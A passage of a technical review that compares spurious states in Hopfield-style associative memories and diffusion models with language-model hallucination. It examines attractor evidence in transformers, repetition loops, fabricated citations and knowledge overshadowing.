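| 8 | Above 0.999 | Below 0.001 |

At β = 4 the update is d → tanh(2d), the one-number system with attractors near 0.96 and −0.96. Here, each attractor is the recall of one pattern mixed with a small amount of the other.

Two patterns are enough to cause blending in this network, so it doesn't require overload. Patterns blend when β is too low for the distance between them. If two patterns of length 1 have a dot product of c, the rule becomes d → tanh(β(1 − c)d/2), and they blend until β reaches 2/(1 − c), which is 20 for c = 0.9. A network can therefore keep unrelated patterns separate but merge similar ones with the same β.

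Adding an unrelated third pattern to two similar ones produces all three kinds of fixed point, depending on β. Suppose all three patterns have length 1, the similar pair has a dot product of 0.9, and the third is orthogonal to both. At β = 1 there is a single fixed point, which contains 38% of each similar pattern and 23% of the third. At β = 10 there are two: an even blend of the similar pair, and the third pattern almost by itself. At β = 30 the similar patterns also have separate fixed points, each still containing 7% of the other pattern.

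The false scientist looked as definite as a stored pattern, but someone who knows the stored patterns can recognize the blend (0.5, 0.5) by its intermediate values.

### Extra memories beside intact ones

In the two-pattern case, a network that blends the patterns has lost them both. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, designed an energy function without this trade-off. They replaced the exponential with a shape from statistics called the Epanechnikov kernel, an upside-down parabola cut off at zero:

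E(x) = −(1/β) log(ε + Σ max(0, 1 − (β/2)|x − ξ|²))

Here |x − ξ| is the distance from the state to a stored pattern, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the energy finite. Each pattern affects only the states within a cut-off radius of √(2/β).

For example, if two patterns lie on a line at positions 0 and 3 and the radius is 2, their regions overlap between 1 and 2. Near 0, only the first pattern's parabola counts, and it peaks exactly at 0. In the overlap, the two parabolas add up to a new one that peaks halfway between the patterns, at 1.5. The sum is 1 at each stored pattern, 0.875 at the midpoint and 0.75 at the edges of the overlap. A higher sum means a lower energy, so the network has three valleys, and the middle one, at 1.5, is a false memory.

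The radius decides what the network can recall:

| Radius | Stable states | Deepest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 and 3 | Both equally |
| 2 | 0, 1.5 and 3 | The stored patterns |
| 2.5 | 0, 1.5 and 3 | The false memory |
| 3.1 | 1.5 only | The false memory |

The stored patterns survive as long as neither lies within the other's region. Recall is then exact because no other pattern pulls on the state near the one being recalled. In the log-sum-exp network, every pattern exerts some pull everywhere, so at β = 4 the state stops at 0.98 of a pattern instead of reaching it.

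With more patterns, the same reasoning applies wherever their regions overlap. Hoover and colleagues proved that the extra minima, which they call emergent memories, lie at the centroids (plain averages) of the patterns whose regions overlap there. At some values of β, their simulations produced orders of magnitude more emergent memories than stored patterns, while the network could still recall over 60% of the stored patterns.

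Hoover and colleagues overstate the difference between emergent memories and classical spurious states when they say the latter appear once a network exceeds its capacity. Mixtures in a Hopfield network are most stable at low loads, and the false scientist appeared without any crosstalk. Their claim that the log-sum-exp energy never has more minima than stored patterns is true for patterns on a line but can fail for three orthonormal patterns. At β = 2.9, the energy then has four minima, which are the even blend of all three patterns and three states each made up of 77% of one pattern. These four coexist only for β between about 2.75 and 3, where recall is poor. The Epanechnikov network goes further, because it forms emergent memories while keeping its stored patterns exact.

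The cut-off also matters for confabulation when a cue lies outside every pattern's region, because the energy there is flat and the state does not move. Hoover and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the network retrieves nothing, and suggest adjusting β so that every cue falls within some region. But not moving is useful in a memory that should recognise when a cue is unfamiliar, and the proposed fix would turn the network back into what Hopfield called a forced categorizer.

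### The comparison with hallucination

Hoover and colleagues describe a language model's hallucination as a confident false statement, especially one about a fact that the model can state correctly in other settings. They say that translating this into memory-network terms requires imagining a model with an explicit energy function and a known set of stored facts. In such a model, two or more facts could interfere and create an energy minimum that resembles a meaningful combination of them but matches none of them. Under these assumptions, they call emergent memories "the memory-system analog of hallucinations".

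These two conditions limit the comparison with language models. Nobody has written down an energy function for a whole language model or listed the facts it has stored, so nobody can check whether a false answer sits at the centroid of several true ones. The comparison also covers only some errors. It fits the question about Myanmar's capital, which the model sometimes answers correctly, but it fits the Treaty of Borgovia less well, because the model has no correct memory to exist beside the false one.

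Hoover and colleagues' image experiments show how an average of stored images can look like a new one. They stored 40 small photographs as lists of 256 numbers, produced by a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. At the chosen β, the memory could recall all 40, but it also had many emergent memories. When converted back into pictures, these looked like plausible new images, although many were blurry. Hoover and colleagues attribute much of the apparent creativity to the compression network, which arranges images so that the midpoint between two of them tends to be meaningful. They repeated the experiment with handwritten digits stored as raw pixels to show clearly that an emergent memory is just an average.

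Whether a blend is convincing therefore depends on the code in which the memory stores its patterns, as well as on the memory itself. A language model's hidden states might well be a code that makes blends convincing, since they have to support fluent text. If so, plain averaging could produce a fluent false answer, but the answer's fluency would not be evidence of averaging.

### Spurious states in image generators

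Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer developed unlearning to get rid of spurious states. However, *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) describes these states in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as the first signs of generative ability.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images and having a neural network estimate that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The process resembles a ball rolling downhill with some random jostling, in a landscape that becomes more rugged as the noise fades. If the network learned its training set perfectly, the landscape would have the log-sum-exp form, with the training images as the stored patterns and lower noise corresponding to a higher β. *The Statistical Thermodynamics of Generative Diffusion Models* presents the same equivalence.

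A perfect learner could only reproduce its training images, so it would be useless as a generator. Pham and colleagues therefore asked what happens as the training set grows too large for a network of limited size to store.

They started with a problem simple enough to plot, in which every training example is a point on a circle of radius 1:

- With 2 training points, the energy minima were at those points, so the model had memorised them.
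- With 9 points, new minima appeared that matched no training point and had lower energy than the training points near them.
- With 1,000 points, the separate minima had merged into a nearly flat valley running around the whole circle, and the model could produce new points anywhere along it.

With infinitely many points and a high β, the energy at distance R from the centre is approximately (R − 1)². It is the same in every direction, so no point on the circle attracts more strongly than another.

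Nobody can plot the energy landscape of a model that generates photographs, so for real images the researchers used duplicates as evidence of attractors. They generated four times as many images as the training set contained and sorted them into three types. Memorised images nearly matched a training image. Spurious images matched no training image but nearly matched another generated image, which suggests that different starting points led to the same false state. Generalised images matched neither a training image nor another generated one.

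They applied this test to four image collections, training models on 38 different amounts of data from each. In all four, memorised images gave way to generalised ones as the training set grew, and spurious images peaked in between. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, memorisation began to fall at about 2,000 training images and levelled off at about 16,000. Spurious images peaked at 5,862, where they made up about 4% of the output. In a smaller network, with 8.9 million parameters instead of 35.7 million, they peaked earlier, at 2,568 images. This fits the idea that spurious states appear when a model runs out of room to memorise.

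One of the spurious images was a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set contained shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none, so the image looks like a blend, but Pham and colleagues don't claim it is one. They define a spurious state by its basin of attraction and say it may or may not be a mixture of training examples.

The rise and fall in the spurious share is more reliable than any single percentage, because the percentages depend on the method. When the researchers generated eight times as many images as the training set contained, instead of four times as many, the spurious share at the CIFAR-10 peak rose from about 4% to 6%. Some images that had counted as generalised were evidently attractors whose duplicates had not yet turned up. The researchers also set the thresholds for a near match by hand, after looking at the images.

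Pham and colleagues tested whether spurious images have basins by adding noise to a finished image and measuring how much the model could remove and still return to the same one. Memorised images had the largest basins, spurious images had somewhat smaller ones, and generalised images had almost none. This supports interpreting duplicates as attractors. Curvature, which measures how sharply the energy rises around an image, gave less consistent results. In some datasets the energy rose most steeply around memorised images and least steeply around generalised ones, but in CIFAR-10 the three types' curvatures overlapped throughout the transition.

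They also examined a few hand-picked examples from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They prompted it with captions from its training data and generated four images per caption, each from different starting noise. Where the curvature was high, the model reproduced the training image. Where it was intermediate, the model kept producing nearly the same picture, with changes such as a different rug pattern or curtain colour. Where it was low, the images varied with the starting noise. The intermediate cases look like spurious states, but a few hand-picked examples can't show how common such states are in a large model.

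Spurious states and generalisation could both result from the same shortage of capacity, so the order of events in the smaller models doesn't show that spurious states help a model to generalise. In the 2026 thesis, which includes these experiments, Pham says the work does not prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

### Useful and false new states

A memory network can benefit from attractors it never stored. According to Pham, a 2025 study by Kalaj and others showed that overloading does not necessarily ruin a network if its patterns share an underlying structure, for instance if they all combine the same set of random features. New attractors then form near unseen examples from the same source, while the stored examples remain retrievable.

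Pham found something similar in diffusion models for text with 24 million to 384 million parameters, which generate a passage by repeatedly revising all of its tokens. After training on little data, the models restored damaged training sentences but changed even the intact words of unfamiliar ones. After training on much more, they restored both equally well, so unseen sentences had become attractors too. The models were more certain about the tokens they restored correctly than about the others. But these experiments tested whether a model returned to the original sentence, not whether the sentence was true. A model could have an equally stable attractor at a well-formed sentence with the wrong date.

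No measured property of a state identifies it as a false memory. Memorised and spurious images both have basins of attraction. In the Epanechnikov network, a false memory can have lower or higher energy than the stored patterns, depending on the radius, and in the CIFAR-10 models, spurious images had the lowest average energy of the three types during the transition. Curvature can help separate isolated states from the flat valley of generalised ones, but it doesn't identify the false memories, because an isolated state can be a faithful copy and a state in the valley can be an invention.

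The circle shows why such a property is hard to find. The average of two training points 10 degrees apart lies 0.996 from the centre, almost exactly on the circle. For two points 90 degrees apart, the average lies 0.71 from the centre, well inside the circle. Both averages form in the same way, so telling the good one from the bad one requires knowing that valid points lie on a circle. Increasing the sharpness β offers some protection. A log-sum-exp memory merges the close pair up to a β of about 132 but the distant pair only up to 2, so at β = 20 it forms only the harmless average.

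That protection works only if similar patterns have similar correct answers, which is often untrue of facts. Questions about the dates of two treaties may be nearly identical, even though one date can't be inferred from the other. Attention sets its weights by comparing keys, then uses them to average values. If two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.9 and β is 10, a query identical to one key gives that key's value a weight of 0.73 and the other value a weight of 0.27. The output therefore mixes the two values even if they represent unrelated dates.

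## Does a transformer behave like an attractor network?

A transformer stores facts in much the same way as a Hopfield network, but there is little evidence that it recalls them by settling into an attractor. The evidence is hard to compare because researchers use the word "dynamics" for three different processes:

| Process | What repeats | What an attractor would be |
|---|---|---|
| Passage through the layers | Each layer adds something to a token's hidden state | A hidden state, or a path of hidden states, that nearby ones move towards |
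| Growth of the text | The model adds a token, then reads the longer text | A phrase or pattern that the text keeps coming back to |
| Feeding outputs back | The model receives its whole previous output as a new input | A text, or a short cycle of texts, that keeps reproducing itself |

Answering a single question involves only the first two processes. The third needs a person or a program to send the output back to the model. An attractor in one process is weak evidence for an attractor in another. For example, a model might keep rewriting the same sentence forever even if no hidden state settles across the layers.

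### Obstacles in the passage through the layers

The idea that a model recalls a fact by falling into a basin mostly concerns the first process. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) treats depth as time because a layer's update, h + f(h), has the same form as a step of Euler's method, which approximates continuous motion with many short steps. This makes it reasonable to speak of a hidden state's path, but it doesn't show that the path settles into a basin, because Euler's method also applies to motion that never settles.

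A Hopfield network applies the same rule at every step, whereas each transformer layer has its own weights. As a simple example, say one layer moves a number halfway to 0 and the next moves it halfway to 1. Repeating either layer alone would draw the number to that layer's attractor, 0 or 1, but if the two alternate, the number ends up switching between 1/3 and 2/3. Different starting numbers still converge, because each pair of layers cuts the distance between them to a quarter. Layers with different weights can therefore draw different starting points onto a common path that doesn't include any single layer's fixed point.

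Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, argue that the attractor description is exact because the stacked layers form an iterated system whose fixed points are the memorised facts. This argument holds only if the layers are much more alike than their separate weights suggest, and there is some evidence that they are. According to *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026), earlier studies found that a linear map converts one layer's hidden states almost perfectly into the next layer's, and that models lose little performance when researchers remove many of their layers.

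Near-linearity also creates a problem for the attractor account. A linear rule that shrinks distances has only one fixed point, so it can't keep two memories apart. Separate basins require a nonlinear rule, such as tanh(2x), and a nearly linear network would have to build up that nonlinearity in small amounts over many layers.

Attractors are defined by long-run behavior. A model stops after a few dozen layers, but that is enough for states to converge if each layer brings them much closer together. Halving the distance between two states at every layer would shrink it by a factor of about 70 billion over 36 layers, while removing only 5% at every layer would leave 16% of it.

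Attention matches one update of a modern Hopfield network, but its stored patterns are the tokens of the current text, so on its own it could only recall something from that text. Shim (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers*, lists further problems:

- The Hopfield theory works out where a state settles while the patterns stay fixed. In a transformer the patterns are themselves hidden states, which change from layer to layer.
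- The theory initially ignores the learned weight matrices. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with different matrices, and the theory gives no consistent way to combine them.
- It has no place for the feed-forward network.

A transformer adds the result of attention to the hidden state, while a Hopfield update replaces the state. In Shim's analysis, the addition pushes hidden states apart, and layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector, pulls them back together.

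Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, bring the two systems closer by changing the transformer. A modern Hopfield network can have two sets of neurons, one for the current state and one for the memories. Ordinary attention is the special case in which the memory neurons respond instantly and each update completely replaces the current state. Masumura and Taki let the memory neurons respond gradually, so that each layer calculates its attention weights from a running average of its own scores and those of earlier layers. At their usual setting, a layer's own scores count for half, the previous layer's for a quarter, and so on. (They call this average a hidden state, but it is separate from a token's hidden state.)

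The change lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) from 22.87 to 20.70. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The change also helped with a known problem of deep transformers, in which the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical. These results suggest that Hopfield theory can lead to better designs, but they don't show that ordinary transformers are attractor networks, since those lack the running average.

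The modified network has no proven energy function either. Masumura and Taki note that the proof that energy always falls requires the same weights in both directions between the two sets of neurons. Attention breaks this condition because it uses separate matrices for keys and values. Without an energy function for the whole transformer, nobody can use Hopfield's argument to show that the process must end at a local energy minimum.

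### Where the facts are stored

A fact that isn't in the text has to come from the weights. In 2021 Mor Geva and others described feed-forward layers as key-value memories. Each layer's first matrix compares the hidden state with many learned patterns, called keys. For each key that matches, the second matrix adds a learned vector, called a value, to the hidden state. For example, a key might match a question about George Washington's birth, and its value might make "1732" more likely.

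Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a simplified version of this memory. It consists of a single matrix:

W = the sum of u eᵀ over all stored facts

Here e is the vector for a fact's key, u is the vector for its answer, and u eᵀ is the table of products of each number in u with each number in e. This is similar to the Hopfield storage rule, which multiplies a pattern by itself instead of an answer by its key. To recall a fact, the memory multiplies W by the key's vector and returns the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

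Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for any memory made of one matrix, with random vectors of d dimensions. The reasoning resembles the crosstalk argument for Hopfield networks. The right answer's score is about 1, and each wrong answer's score varies around 0 with a typical size of √n/d, where n is the number of facts. With n facts there are n − 1 wrong answers, and the largest of their scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. Recall fails once this largest score reaches 1, which gives

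d² = 2n ln n

For vectors of 2,048 numbers, the formula gives a capacity of about 174,000 facts. A Hopfield network with 2,048 neurons can store about 283 random patterns. Much of the difference arises because the Hopfield network has to restore all 2,048 values of a pattern, while the key-value memory only has to pick one answer out of 174,000, which takes about 17 yes-or-no choices.

Recall gets worse gradually beyond the limit. Barnfield and colleagues showed that the right answer can remain near the top of the ranking even when it no longer comes first for every key, so later layers could still pick it out.

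Real transformers have more places to store facts than this single matrix. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a synthetic task where a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens. It needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts, and those parameters can be in the feed-forward layer or in attention. Saying that feed-forward layers store the facts is therefore a simplification, even in theory.

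Neither memory settles into a stable state, because the answer it returns is a different kind of vector from the key it takes in, so it can't clean up its output by processing it again. If a query is 60% one key and 40% another, and the two keys are perpendicular, their answers score about 0.6 and 0.4, and the first becomes the output. A single output token can't be a blend, although an answer of several tokens could still combine parts of different facts.

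Such a system can also produce plausible errors without an attractor. When Nichani and colleagues analysed how a simplified attention model learns, they found a stage they call "hallucination", in which the model's output depends only on the relation. If asked for a country's capital, a model at that stage would name a capital, regardless of which country the question was about.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that feed-forward layers resemble Hopfield storage. It proves that such a layer's output equals a sum of the outputs of stored examples, each weighted by how similar its input is to the current input. The similarity measure corrects for correlated features, much as the projection rule corrects a Hopfield network for correlated patterns. But the proof works for any sufficiently varied set of examples, including inputs that have nothing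 to do with facts, so it can't show which facts a layer has stored.

Garcia and colleagues' results on noise are more informative. Attention passes an imperfect query to the feed-forward layer, so the right answer needs a clear lead over its competitors, which they call the decoding margin. They trained a small transformer block with attention only, froze it, and inserted feed-forward layers of different widths that already stored a set of facts. A layer stores all its facts once the smallest margin is above zero, but the whole block answered reliably only when that margin was well above zero.

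A clear lead means that a whole region of queries produces the same answer. This region looks like a basin, but the queries inside it don't move towards a common state. Any classifier divides its inputs into such regions.

### Slopes inside Qwen2.5-3B

Liang and colleagues looked for attractor-like behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 36 layers, by calculating the Jacobians (matrices of slopes) of its components. Like any square matrix, a Jacobian J splits into two parts, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped:

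- the symmetric part, S = ½(J + Jᵀ), which stretches or squeezes along perpendicular directions
- the antisymmetric part, A = ½(J − Jᵀ), which rotates

A state moves straight downhill on an energy landscape only if the Jacobian of its movement is symmetric everywhere. The rule of movement is symmetric for a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and antisymmetric for one that circles forever at the same height. Hopfield's proof also depended on symmetric weights.

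To measure symmetry, they correlated the Jacobian's entries with their mirror images across the diagonal, which gives 1 for a fully symmetric matrix and −1 for a fully antisymmetric one. They did this at seven layers and averaged over five prompts. The average was 0.59 for the part of attention that writes content into the hidden state (value-output), with a peak of 0.72 at layer 15, and about 0 for the part that determines which tokens to attend to (query-key). The symmetric part, measured by the sum of its squared entries, was at least 25 times larger in the feed-forward networks than in the attention parts.

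Liang and colleagues conclude from these numbers that feed-forward networks shape the basins and that value-output carries out recall within them. The 25-fold difference doesn't establish the first point, because squaring removes the slope's sign, so symmetric slopes of −0.5 and +0.5 both become 0.25. When a layer adds its output to the hidden state, a slope of −0.5 halves a small displacement, while a slope of +0.5 makes it 50% larger. The measurement therefore shows that feed-forward networks have a strong effect, but not whether they attract or repel nearby states.

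The value-output symmetry is real but depends on where the heads attend. The correlation is only about 0.02 when calculated from the weights alone. It rises in the middle layers because many heads there give nearly all their attention to the first token. The few remaining heads dominate the Jacobian, and they happen to have symmetric matrices. At layer 15, one head gave 81% of its attention to the current token and had a symmetry of 0.71. The mid-layer peak also appeared in four other model families, but it was lower in larger models.

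This partial symmetry suggests a candidate for an energy function, and Liang and colleagues tested it. They had trained the model on made-up codes, so they knew which codes it had stored. They checked whether the energy at each layer distinguished stored items from unknown ones. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the energy ranks a random stored item and a random unknown one in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.87 before the first layer, then fluctuated, and was only 0.65 at layer 29. They attribute the early signal to a side effect of training and call the result negative.

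Other measurements also do not show hidden states settling smoothly. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found that hidden states oscillate during reasoning at every model size and in every subject it tested, and suggests this may be because attention and feed-forward networks alternate. But a system can oscillate and still converge to an attractor. For example, applying f(x) = −0.5x repeatedly, starting from 1, gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, which alternate in sign as they approach 0.

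*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos, in which tiny differences between two states grow until the states have little in common. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that a stored fact pulls nearby states towards it. But some chaotic systems do have attractors, in the sense that every path ends up in the same region and then moves unpredictably within it.

### Concept attractors

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, propose that a model's layers draw the hidden states of all prompts about one concept into a small region. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share almost no words, but by layer 24 their hidden states were close together and separate from those for Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. Prompts about other kinds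 of concept clustered at other layers, such as layer 19 for programming languages.

To explain the clusters, Chytas and Singh fitted a simple rule to each concept. The rule multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, and repeating it should turn the hidden states before the first layer into those at layer 24. They required the rule to shrink distances, which guarantees that it has an attractor. A good fit therefore shows that an attractor could describe the change, not that the model has one. The matrix also has millions of adjustable entries and there are few prompts per concept, so the rule could fit many patterns unrelated to attraction.

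The clusters are useful whatever their cause. Chytas and Singh averaged the hidden states for each world and converted the averages into tokens. The Harry Potter average produced "Hogwarts" and "wizard", but also "£". They also used cluster averages in a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget fictional authors, blocking questions about those authors. On the easiest version of the benchmark, the overlap between the model's answers and the forbidden ones fell from 98% to below 1%, and the model's other abilities were unaffected. The method only checks whether a hidden state is close to a known average, so its success is evidence that clusters exist, but not that hidden states are pulled towards them.

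### Loops in generated text

The case for attractors is stronger in the other two processes, where the model applies the same weights at every step. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, generated 12,000 continuations of five prompts with 11 models. A growing text can't return to an earlier state, so they looked for repeated sentences. At low temperatures, most continuations repeated one sentence, cycled through a few, or kept returning to earlier ones. On average, such continuations stopped being the majority at a temperature of about 0.52. At a temperature of 1, about 93% of continuations were complex or noisy.

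In the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, Johnson and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that was closely related to repetition. Pushing the hidden state along it during generation at temperature 1 raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by about 26 percentage points. They describe the position x along this direction with a rule that includes a cubic term, −cx³, which can create two attractors. But a linear rule predicted the next position from the current one about as well as curved rules did, and adding the previous position improved predictions more than adding curvature. The data are therefore consistent with a direction that controls repetition, but they don't demonstrate two attractors.

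These loops are also different from confabulation. A model can give a false answer about a treaty in a single sentence without repeating it, and it can get stuck in a loop repeating a true sentence.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the third process by having models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate between two groups of similar wordings, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The researchers scored this resemblance from 0 to 1, where 1 means every text exactly repeats the one from two rounds earlier. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

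The cycle survived most attempts to break it:

- Switching randomly between four prompts, or between four models, did not stop it.
- Raising the temperature made the texts differ more, but the cycle remained until the output became nonsense.
- Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.
- A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered it from 0.80 to 0.67. At 0.67, texts two rounds apart still differed only about half as much as a text and its direct paraphrase.

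This is good evidence for an attractor in the loop as a whole, although the task itself may explain much of it. If two sentences are paraphrases of each other, returning to the earlier one is always a valid response. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles when models translated a text back and forth. When they showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and required something different from both, the cycle grew from two steps to three. The result could matter for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own output, but it doesn't explain why a model invents a fact the first time someone asks.

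### A network that builds attractors it was never trained on

A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Training changes only the output weights. After training, the network receives its own predictions as input and applies the same rule for as long as it runs, which makes its attractors much easier to study than a transformer's.

O'Hagan, Keane and Flynn (2025), in *Confabulation dynamics in a reservoir computer*, trained reservoir computers to imitate the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution traces a butterfly-shaped path that never exactly repeats. They built 50 random networks of 100 neurons each and started each network from 100 random states. Some starts led to the butterfly-shaped path and others to "untrained attractors", such as a fixed point or a simple loop, that appeared nowhere in the training data.

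How often this happened depended on how strongly the neurons were connected. With no connections, every network had only untrained attractors. With very weak connections, most networks had a poor copy of the butterfly and at least one untrained attractor. At moderate strengths, the most common outcome was a good copy and no untrained attractor, but failures became more frequent again as the connections grew stronger.

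O'Hagan and colleagues attribute the untrained attractors to the network's bounded state. The neurons' S-shaped response keeps every value within limits, so when the network fails to reproduce the butterfly, its state can't grow without limit and has to end up somewhere else. In one network, they gradually changed the connection strength until the copy of the butterfly became unstable, and the state then moved to an untrained loop.

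They also trained networks to produce one loop at one setting of a control input and a different loop at another. At some settings in between, neither loop was stable, and the network settled into an attractor it had not been trained to produce. Training on more intermediate settings reduced these gaps but did not remove them all.

These results fit the missing-memory claim about confabulation better than the blending claim, because an untrained attractor fills a gap and need not resemble any mixture of what the network learned. O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that untrained attractors are an intrinsic feature of learning systems with bounded states, but many of their own networks at moderate strengths showed none. A bounded state guarantees that the system ends up somewhere, but not that it has a false attractor alongside the trained one. The closest parallel in a transformer is text generation,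 which applies the same weights at every step. The layers are a weaker parallel, because their weights differ and the process soon stops.

### Three tests for an attractor

An attractor claim about a language model should pass three tests.

If a transformer behaves like an attractor network, states that start far apart within one basin should end up close together. The reservoir experiments tested this with random starting states. For a fact in a language model, researchers could replace the hidden state at an early layer with various others and see whether they converge. States that belong to different facts must stay apart, because a system in which every state converges to one point has an attractor but can't use it to store more than one memory.

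If a transformer behaves like an attractor network, a displaced hidden state should move back. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tested this by moving hidden states to new positions at different depths and comparing their later paths with the normal one. States moved at layers 7, 15 or 23 recovered fairly well. States moved at the start often ended far from the normal path, and those moved at layer 31, the second-to-last, did worst, though they had almost no layers left to recover. The mid-layer recovery is some of the best evidence for attraction within the layers. But the states returned to an average path, which doesn't show that each fact has its own basin.

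The distance has to shrink in absolute terms. Hidden states tend to grow as they pass through the layers, so a push of fixed size becomes smaller relative to the state even if nothing pulls the state back.

Giving the right answer despite noise is also not enough to show that a transformer behaves like an attractor network. Liang and colleagues added noise to the model's input vectors while it recalled the made-up codes. A version trained on many wordings of the question made no errors when the noise in each number was 0.5% of the vector's length, which adds up to about 23% of that length across all 2,048 numbers. At four times that level, nearly every answer was wrong. Recall therefore tolerates a fair amount of noise, but so does a key-value memory when the correct key matches the input much better than the others do, and that kind of memory doesn't return the noisy input to a stored state.

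**A boundary between basins.** If a transformer behaves like an attractor network, gradually moving the starting state from one basin to another should barely change the end state until it suddenly jumps. Repeatedly applying tanh(2x) produces such a jump when the starting number crosses zero. In a transformer, the jump has to appear in the hidden state. A jump in the output is weak evidence, because greedy decoding switches tokens as soon as their probabilities cross, even if the hidden state has changed smoothly.

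A layer can cluster prompts without passing any of these tests. Suppose a layer keeps one number that represents the topic of a prompt and sets all the others to zero. Prompts about the same topic would form a tight cluster. But raising the topic number by 0.3 would leave it 0.3 too high, because nothing in the layer pulls it back.

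## Do language models combine stored facts into false ones?

Language models confuse stored facts with one another, but in most experiments one fact displaces another instead of merging with it. The clearest signs of merging come from made-up citations, and even those may have a simpler explanation.

### What would count as a blend

Suppose a model has learned that diplomats signed one treaty in Lisbon in 1668 and another in Madrid in 1750. If someone asks for the place and year of a third treaty, the model might answer "Lisbon, 1750", a blend of the place from one fact and the year from the other. "Madrid, 1750" would be a displacement, because the whole answer comes from a single fact about the wrong treaty.

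Showing that a model blended stored facts requires evidence from both its text and its hidden state. In the text, the parts of false answers should trace back to two or more learned facts more often than chance would produce, because a model that picked a capital and a year at random would sometimes answer "Lisbon, 1750" without using the stored facts about either treaty. The hidden state should lie between the states that represent those facts, and closer to them than to the states for randomly chosen pairs of facts.

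The criterion for a blend has to apply to the parts of the answer, not to the question and answer together. If a model is asked where Barack Obama was born and answers "Chicago", the question and answer together join Obama's birth to a city where he later lived. If that counted as a blend, so would nearly every wrong answer, because a wrong answer attaches something from elsewhere to the subject of the question.

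A blend of stored facts is not necessarily an attractor. For a blend to match the energy minima that Hoover and colleagues compared to hallucinations, nearby states would also have to move toward it.

### Made-up citations

Mixtures are easy to spot in citations because a citation has several parts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models and examined their fabricated and untraceable citations by hand. Some author lists combined real-sounding surnames from the right field but matched no paper, a pattern the paper calls "author bricolage". Some titles closely paraphrased real ones, and some citations paired a well-known journal or conference with a title it had never published. Each part looked right but the combination did not exist, much like the false scientist in the 12-neuron network.

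In an earlier study, described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%, often by joining real authors' names to fictitious titles.

A model could produce the same mixtures by choosing each surname separately from the names that are common in a field. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the parts of a mixture come from a few particular papers more often than separate choices would predict. Even then, they would have tested only the text, not the hidden state.

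### Knowledge overshadowing

The term "amalgamated hallucination" comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, who use it for false statements that mingle true ones. They attribute these errors to knowledge overshadowing, in which a model follows one condition in a question and ignores another. Condition A overshadows condition B if

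p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

so that deleting B from the question barely changes the answer.

When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, listed Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein.

The researchers then trained several models further on made-up facts so they could control how often each fact appeared. The popular answer appeared between 10 and 100 times as often as the rare one. They calculated a relative error rate, which is how often a model gave the popular answer to the rare question divided by how often it gave the popular answer when that was correct. For example, rates of 45% and 90% would give a relative error rate of 50%.

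| Task and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events, Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Dates of events, Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Places of events, Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Places of events, Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Random sequences, Pythia-410M | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Random sequences, Llama-2-7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

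A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), turned these trends into formulas. The researchers trained models from scratch on random token sequences and varied one factor at a time:

- relative popularity, P: how many times as often the popular facts appear as the rare ones
- relative length, L: the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that sets the rare fact apart
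- model size, S

For example, "A famous singer in North Korea is" has a relative length of 7, because only one of its seven words, "singer", rules out the country's leader. One model completed the sentence with "Kim Jong Un".

The relative error rate R rose with the logarithm of each factor. For popularity, the formula is

R = α log(P/P_c)

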